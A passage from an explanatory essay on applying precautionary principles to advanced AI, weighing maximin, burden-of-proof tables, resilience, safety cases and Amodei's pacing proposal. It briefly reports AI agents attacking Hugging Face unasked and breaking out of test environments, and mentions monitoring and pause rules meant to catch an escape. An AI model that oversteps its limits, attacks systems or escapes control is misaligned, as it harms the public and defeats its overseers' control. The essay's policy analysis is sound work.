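Advanced AI may well meet the first condition. Narayanan and Kapoor think that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, and Cowen thinks that nobody can foresee the long run. People usually use both views to argue against restricting AI, but here they help justify applying an extremely cautious rule to it. For someone who trusts Alexander's 20% estimate, AI doesn't meet the condition, and they should use expected value instead.

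The second condition is much harder to meet. Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone who now has a disease that AI could cure cares a great deal about getting more than the present world can offer. A healthy person with a comfortable income may care much less, but a government has to decide for both. The condition is easier to meet if the cautious option is a short delay, because people then give up only a few years of the benefits.

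Extinction clearly meets the third condition. However, the cautious option must not have an equally terrible outcome. Cowen would say that it does have one, since people without advanced AI may be unable to stop some other disaster.

Gardiner uses the fourth condition to keep far-fetched possibilities from changing maximin's answer. Recent events make some serious harm from AI look realistic. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Getting from there to human extinction would take further steps, and people disagree about how plausible those are.

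To call an outcome realistic, a person has to think its probability isn't negligible. This is compatible with the first condition, because she can be confident that a risk is above one in a million without knowing whether it is 1% or 30%. But someone who knew nothing about AI couldn't use Gardiner's rule, because she would need some evidence that the catastrophe could happen.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches our intuitions about the central cases. It instead proposes a handful of precautionary practices from navigation, which nobody can rank from weaker to stronger. For example, a captain in fog slows down and sounds the horn. Maximin would instead keep her in port for as long as a collision was a realistic possibility.

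Gardiner's first condition might also be unnecessary. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends the precautionary principle on the grounds that people may reasonably dislike risk, which it treats as a better foundation than dislike of unknown odds. Suppose a minister knows that a technology has exactly a 1.5% chance of being catastrophic. As in the earlier example, going ahead is worth 100 if the technology is safe and −1,000 if it isn't, and delaying is worth 80 if it is safe and −60 if it isn't. Going ahead has the higher expected value, 83.5 against 77.9. One way to give bad outcomes extra weight is to square the probability of the good one, which lowers it from 98.5% to about 97%. With this weighting, going ahead is worth about 67 and delaying about 76, so she should delay even though she knows the odds exactly.

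### Precautions that carry risks of their own

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle. Regulation carries risks too, as a ban on a new vaccine does, so a government that must avoid every serious risk is allowed neither to regulate nor to refrain from regulating.

Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They notice dangers that are easy to imagine, and they dislike losing what they have more than missing a gain. Both tendencies could affect the argument about AI. Films have made murderous robots easy to imagine, but it's harder to picture the patients who will die because a cure arrived three years late. Sunstein still accepts a narrower rule for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign probabilities, as long as regulators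 also consider what the precautions would cost and what new dangers they would create.

Manson objects on logical grounds that the catastrophe principle can also forbid the precautions it requires. Suppose a government cuts carbon emissions to prevent a climate catastrophe. The cuts might cause a depression, which might bring extremists to power, who might start a nuclear war. This is far-fetched, but the principle requires only that a catastrophe be possible, so the government must not cut emissions either. Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the reward might be infinite, has the same problem. God might instead reward people who follow the evidence and punish those who believe in order to be safe.

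The philosopher Daniel Steel answered these objections by requiring any precaution to meet standards of consistency and efficiency, which he treats together as an account of proportionality. Consistency means that whoever uses a version of the principle to justify a measure must apply the same version to the measure itself, and drop the measure if it fails. Efficiency means that, among the measures that pass, people should prefer those with fewer harmful side effects.

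If a government counted only harms that could come about through a mechanism scientists have at least partly observed, Manson's nuclear war would no longer count. Loss of control over AI probably would count, because AI agents have already broken out of their test environments. The government would also have to apply this test to the harms of a permanent ban on advanced AI. The ban may fail, since AI already helps with medical research and a ban would lead to more deaths from disease. Two months of extra testing before each new model would pass much more easily.

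Steel's reply rebuts the claim that precaution always forbids every option. It also favors modest precautions, because they are less likely than drastic ones to cause serious harm themselves. Supporters of a ban would have to argue that the danger from AI is much better established than the harm from going without it, or so much worse that the same standard doesn't rule out the ban. Somebody still has to decide how much evidence of a danger is needed before precaution applies, and most of the disagreement about AI started with that question.

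### What a burden of proof can settle

Cowen asked people who worry about an AI catastrophe for a peer-reviewed model of how it would happen. Many people who want a ban ask developers for a scientific consensus that AI is safe. Nobody has produced either, so each side wins the argument if its own standard of proof is used.

How much the burden of proof matters depends on how often anyone can prove that a technology is safe or dangerous. Suppose that of 100 new technologies, 90 are harmless and worth 100 each, and ten are dangerous and would each cause a loss of 1,000. A government can allow each technology unless somebody shows that it is dangerous, or forbid it unless somebody shows that it is safe.

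| Harmless ones that can be shown safe | Dangerous ones that can be shown dangerous | Total value if allowed unless shown dangerous | Total value if forbidden unless shown safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | −1,000 | 0 |
| 30% | 50% | 4,000 | 2,700 |
| 80% | 50% | 4,000 | 7,200 |
| 30% | 90% | 8,000 | 2,700 |

Neither rule is better in every row. In the third row, the stricter rule allows 72 harmless technologies and no dangerous ones, while the looser rule allows all 90 harmless ones and five dangerous ones. Medicines are like the third row, because a good trial can usually show that a safe drug is safe. Where nobody can prove anything, as in the first row, the choice of who bears the burden of proof decides whether everything is allowed or everything is forbidden. AI beyond human ability is currently close to the first row, so neither side can win the argument by pointing out that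 the other has no proof.

The burden of proof also affects who looks for evidence. AI companies know more about their models than anyone else. If they may go ahead until somebody shows a danger, they have little commercial reason to search for one or to publish what they find. If they must first show that their models are safe, they have a strong reason to investigate, but also a reason to present the results favourably.

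### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with advice from more than 100 independent experts, describes governments' choice as an "evidence dilemma". AI systems are improving quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may get stuck with measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

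The dilemma arises because companies replace AI models faster than researchers can study their effects. If it takes two years to study how a model affects people, and companies replace their models every six months, the finished study describes a model four generations old. More funding would produce more studies but might not make them any faster. The report is meant to help by summarizing what researchers know and don't know. It doesn't set a default for whether companies should continue or wait in the meantime, so under existing law they may usually continue.

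In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that evidence is essential, but think that governments will systematically neglect the dangers that are hardest to study if they may regulate only when the evidence is very strong. Among the calls for evidence they cite is an article from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, "Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst". Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s used demands for more evidence to delay regulation and protect their profits.

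That history shows that a demand for evidence can be insincere, but insincerity doesn't make the demand wrong. By the mid-1960s there was good evidence that cigarettes were harmful, whereas nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause extinction. Their stronger argument is that governments should begin with rules that produce evidence, and they list fifteen goals for such rules. Companies would register their models, assess the risks, let outsiders check the assessments, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Development would continue in the meantime, but companies could no longer keep the relevant facts to themselves. Sceptics who want better evidence before any ban have good reason to support these rules, because the evidence could prove them right.

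### Resilience while AI develops

Narayanan and Kapoor also make reducing uncertainty a main goal of government policy in *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through society gradually and stay under human control, as earlier technologies did. They call this the median outcome, but they admit they can't be certain of it and don't give it a probability.

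Their approach to catastrophic risk is resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm wherever it comes from. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, lists four kinds of measure:

- protecting democratic institutions and civil society
- building the technical and policy skills that effective defences require
- measures that would be beneficial however AI develops
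- measures that make sense only if AI stays under human control.

Keeping offline copies of a hospital's records is a simple example of the third kind. The copies help if an AI or a human criminal attacks the hospital's computers, or if the building floods. People can see that the copies are useful without knowing how likely any of these events is, so this is the kind of robust policy that Lempert and his colleagues look for.

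Narayanan and Kapoor are much more critical of nonproliferation, meaning attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They think it is infeasible, and that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In a 2026 follow-up essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. They concede that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience, and expect that governments that don't start will end up taking extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective.

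Under this approach, companies keep building and releasing AI, and anyone who wants to stop them bears the burden of proof. That is reasonable for disasters from which people can recover, but much less so for extinction, which would leave nobody to recover. Planning for the median outcome also has the same weakness as Bates's claim that the risk is probably below 3%. Someone can be right about the median while ignoring the cases that account for most of the expected harm. Resilience could still prevent some of those catastrophes by stopping an AI early, for example by making computers harder to hijack.

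The approach doesn't depend on believing that AI is normal. The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls that belief deeply wrong, yet accepts that the policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that because AI is so unusual, it is especially important for the West not to slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks. RAND recommends resilience as a hedge, partly because a country that loses the race to build advanced AI could still come out ahead if it manages the risks better than the winner. People with very different views of AI can therefore agree on these measures, though they are likely to disagree about whether they are enough.

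### A ban until scientists agree

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will build it "safely and controllably". The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the text. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time.

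This is the second version of the precautionary principle. Superintelligence would be prohibited by default, and people who want to build it would have to get the ban lifted. The ban would cover only superintelligence, and its supporters hope that other AI tools will help people flourish. They would therefore give up much less of AI's potential benefit than opponents of all AI would, though nobody knows how much of what Amodei hopes for would require superintelligence.

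Consensus is a demanding standard. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, so many would have to change their minds before there was broad agreement that the technology is safe. It is also unclear who would decide whether they agreed. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes giving NeurIPS, a large AI conference, the leading role in establishing consensus on AI policy. But many of its attendees work for companies that would profit from lifting the ban, and a panel of safety researchers might have the opposite bias.

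If superintelligence is safe but nobody can ever convincingly show that it is, a temporary ban becomes permanent. Supporters of the ban could answer that researchers would have time and a strong reason to look for a convincing argument. Whether they would find one depends on how much they can learn without building the system, which also determines how useful a pause would be.

Safety research alone could not satisfy the condition about public support, because people might accept that superintelligence is safe and still not want to live alongside it. A commenter on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a forum post about the letter, quoted polling in which 64% opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe and 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The poll is evidence that many people would put the burden of proof on developers, but not evidence about how large the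 risk is.

### Safety cases before training

A year later, OpenAI accepted part of that burden. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as a way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

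On 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes. A run would stop unless somebody had made the case for continuing. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

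The journalist 卜淑情, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the review would work. A member of another team looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team must respond to it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run.

Suppose each of three reviewers would miss 30% of dangerous runs and wrongly object to 10% of safe ones. If they judge independently, only 2.7% of dangerous runs will get past all three, but at least one reviewer will object to about 27% of safe runs. OpenAI has therefore chosen a rule that makes unnecessary delays more likely in exchange for fewer disasters. If the reviewers all read the same document and share its assumptions, more than 2.7% of dangerous runs will get past all three.

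Shared assumptions have undermined safety cases before. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because Nimrods had flown successfully for thirty years. The dissenting report is meant to prevent this kind of mistake, but for it to work, its author must be free to criticize colleagues.

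OpenAI also applies a small-scale version of the rule to its monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), staff who receive a serious alert should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This strict default is easy to defend because a needless pause wastes a few hours of work, while missing a real escape could do far more harm.

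The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out. In its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves to each new stage, from research to use by employees and then by the public.

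Twelve days later, OpenAI proposed a similar rule for the whole industry. In *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue that developers should pass each new threshold of capability only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. They want to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. To pass the first one, a developer would have to show that it can still monitor what its models are doing. Altman and Brockman also write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

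Like the October 2025 statement, this proposal makes progress conditional on demonstrating safety, but it lets development continue up to the next threshold and doesn't require the developer to obtain a consensus of scientists or the public. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures, and that the proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits. If nobody else enforces them, each developer has to prove its systems safe and also judge whether it has done so.

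### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei's September essay proposes a different default, in which development continues more slowly. He thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time, and studying the models of that period to learn about dangerous ones would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This argument for delay has the right form because it includes a claim about what people would learn.

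His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

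Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei doesn't want the others to wait for legislation. His June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should set voluntary standards while governments work on laws.

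On 30 November, he outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), companies would assess the risks before training or using advanced models, and the government could block models that failed independent tests. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one.

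Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for now. It has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that it had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Most of these may have been minor, but the fixes are some evidence that a developer can use a delay productively.

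A waiting period before researchers can use a new model would have little effect in ordinary conditions but a large one if AI started to improve itself very quickly, which is the situation Amodei fears. Suppose a company finishes a new model every six months, and its researchers use the previous model during the wait. If each model lets them work 10% faster than the last, a 14-day wait reduces their progress over the six months by less than 1%, and a 90-day wait by about 4.5%. If each model makes them ten times faster, the reductions are about 7% and 45%. Even then, a 14-day wait would not slow progress much, but it would give people a chance to examine the new model first.

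Amodei would require developers to show that each model is safe enough, but he puts the burden of proof for the technology as a whole on its critics. He calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and says that he believes people can build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Critics therefore have to persuade him that people can't build AI safely, which is hard to do before anyone has tried.

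Mowshowitz objects to this second default. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that Amodei has to assume that competent operation and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, and that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz thinks that even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate". If Mowshowitz is right, a company could pass every test in the proposed law and still build something that nobody can control, because the tests would be too weak to reveal the danger.

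### Washington and Beijing

Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης* reported that leaders of rival companies quickly supported Amodei's September proposal, but that President Trump criticized it. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Trump's reason, that "whoever wins AI wins". Trump could think AI quite dangerous and still say this, so he isn't necessarily committing the safe uncertainty fallacy. His argument is a shorter version of Cowen's point about China, and both depend on how dangerous it would be to come first. Romero also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposed slowdown an attempt to curb China's AI development. Each country therefore has a reason to distrust a slowdown the other proposes.

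The White House has accepted some precautions. Amodei notes that it has set up a channel with China for reporting incidents, and that its Accord on Super Intelligence recommends steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. But it hasn't agreed to slow down, so federal policy still lets companies proceed by default.

Some members of Congress would reverse that default. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) collects their responses to Amodei's first essay. Senator Chris Van Hollen said that OpenAI should withdraw GPT-6 Astra, its latest model, if it can't guarantee safety. If a guarantee means certainty, no drug company could meet that standard. Representative Ted Lieu asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic can turn off its models "now and in the future". Engineers can test whether current models can be turned off, but they can't test models that don't exist yet.

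Representative Ro Khanna wants to ban self-improving AI and make companies liable for the harm their systems do. Liability would let companies act without first proving their systems safe, and would make them pay for any harm that resulted. This gives them a reason to be careful about harms they could afford to pay for, but it can't deter extinction in the same way, because nobody would survive to sue.

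Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would ban superintelligent AI permanently. Unlike the prohibition called for in the October 2025 statement, this ban would not end if developers showed that their systems were safe. It is therefore closer to the catastrophe principle, and its supporters must argue that no future evidence could make superintelligence worth the risk, or that no government could be trusted to judge that evidence.

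Until Congress acts, the companies mostly decide for themselves when to stop. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, even though this put it at a real competitive disadvantage and it didn't know whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Such a pause has limited benefit if rivals carry on. If two companies each create an independent 5% risk of catastrophe, and one halves its risk by pausing, the total falls only from about 9.8% to 7.4%. If both do so, it falls to about 4.9%.
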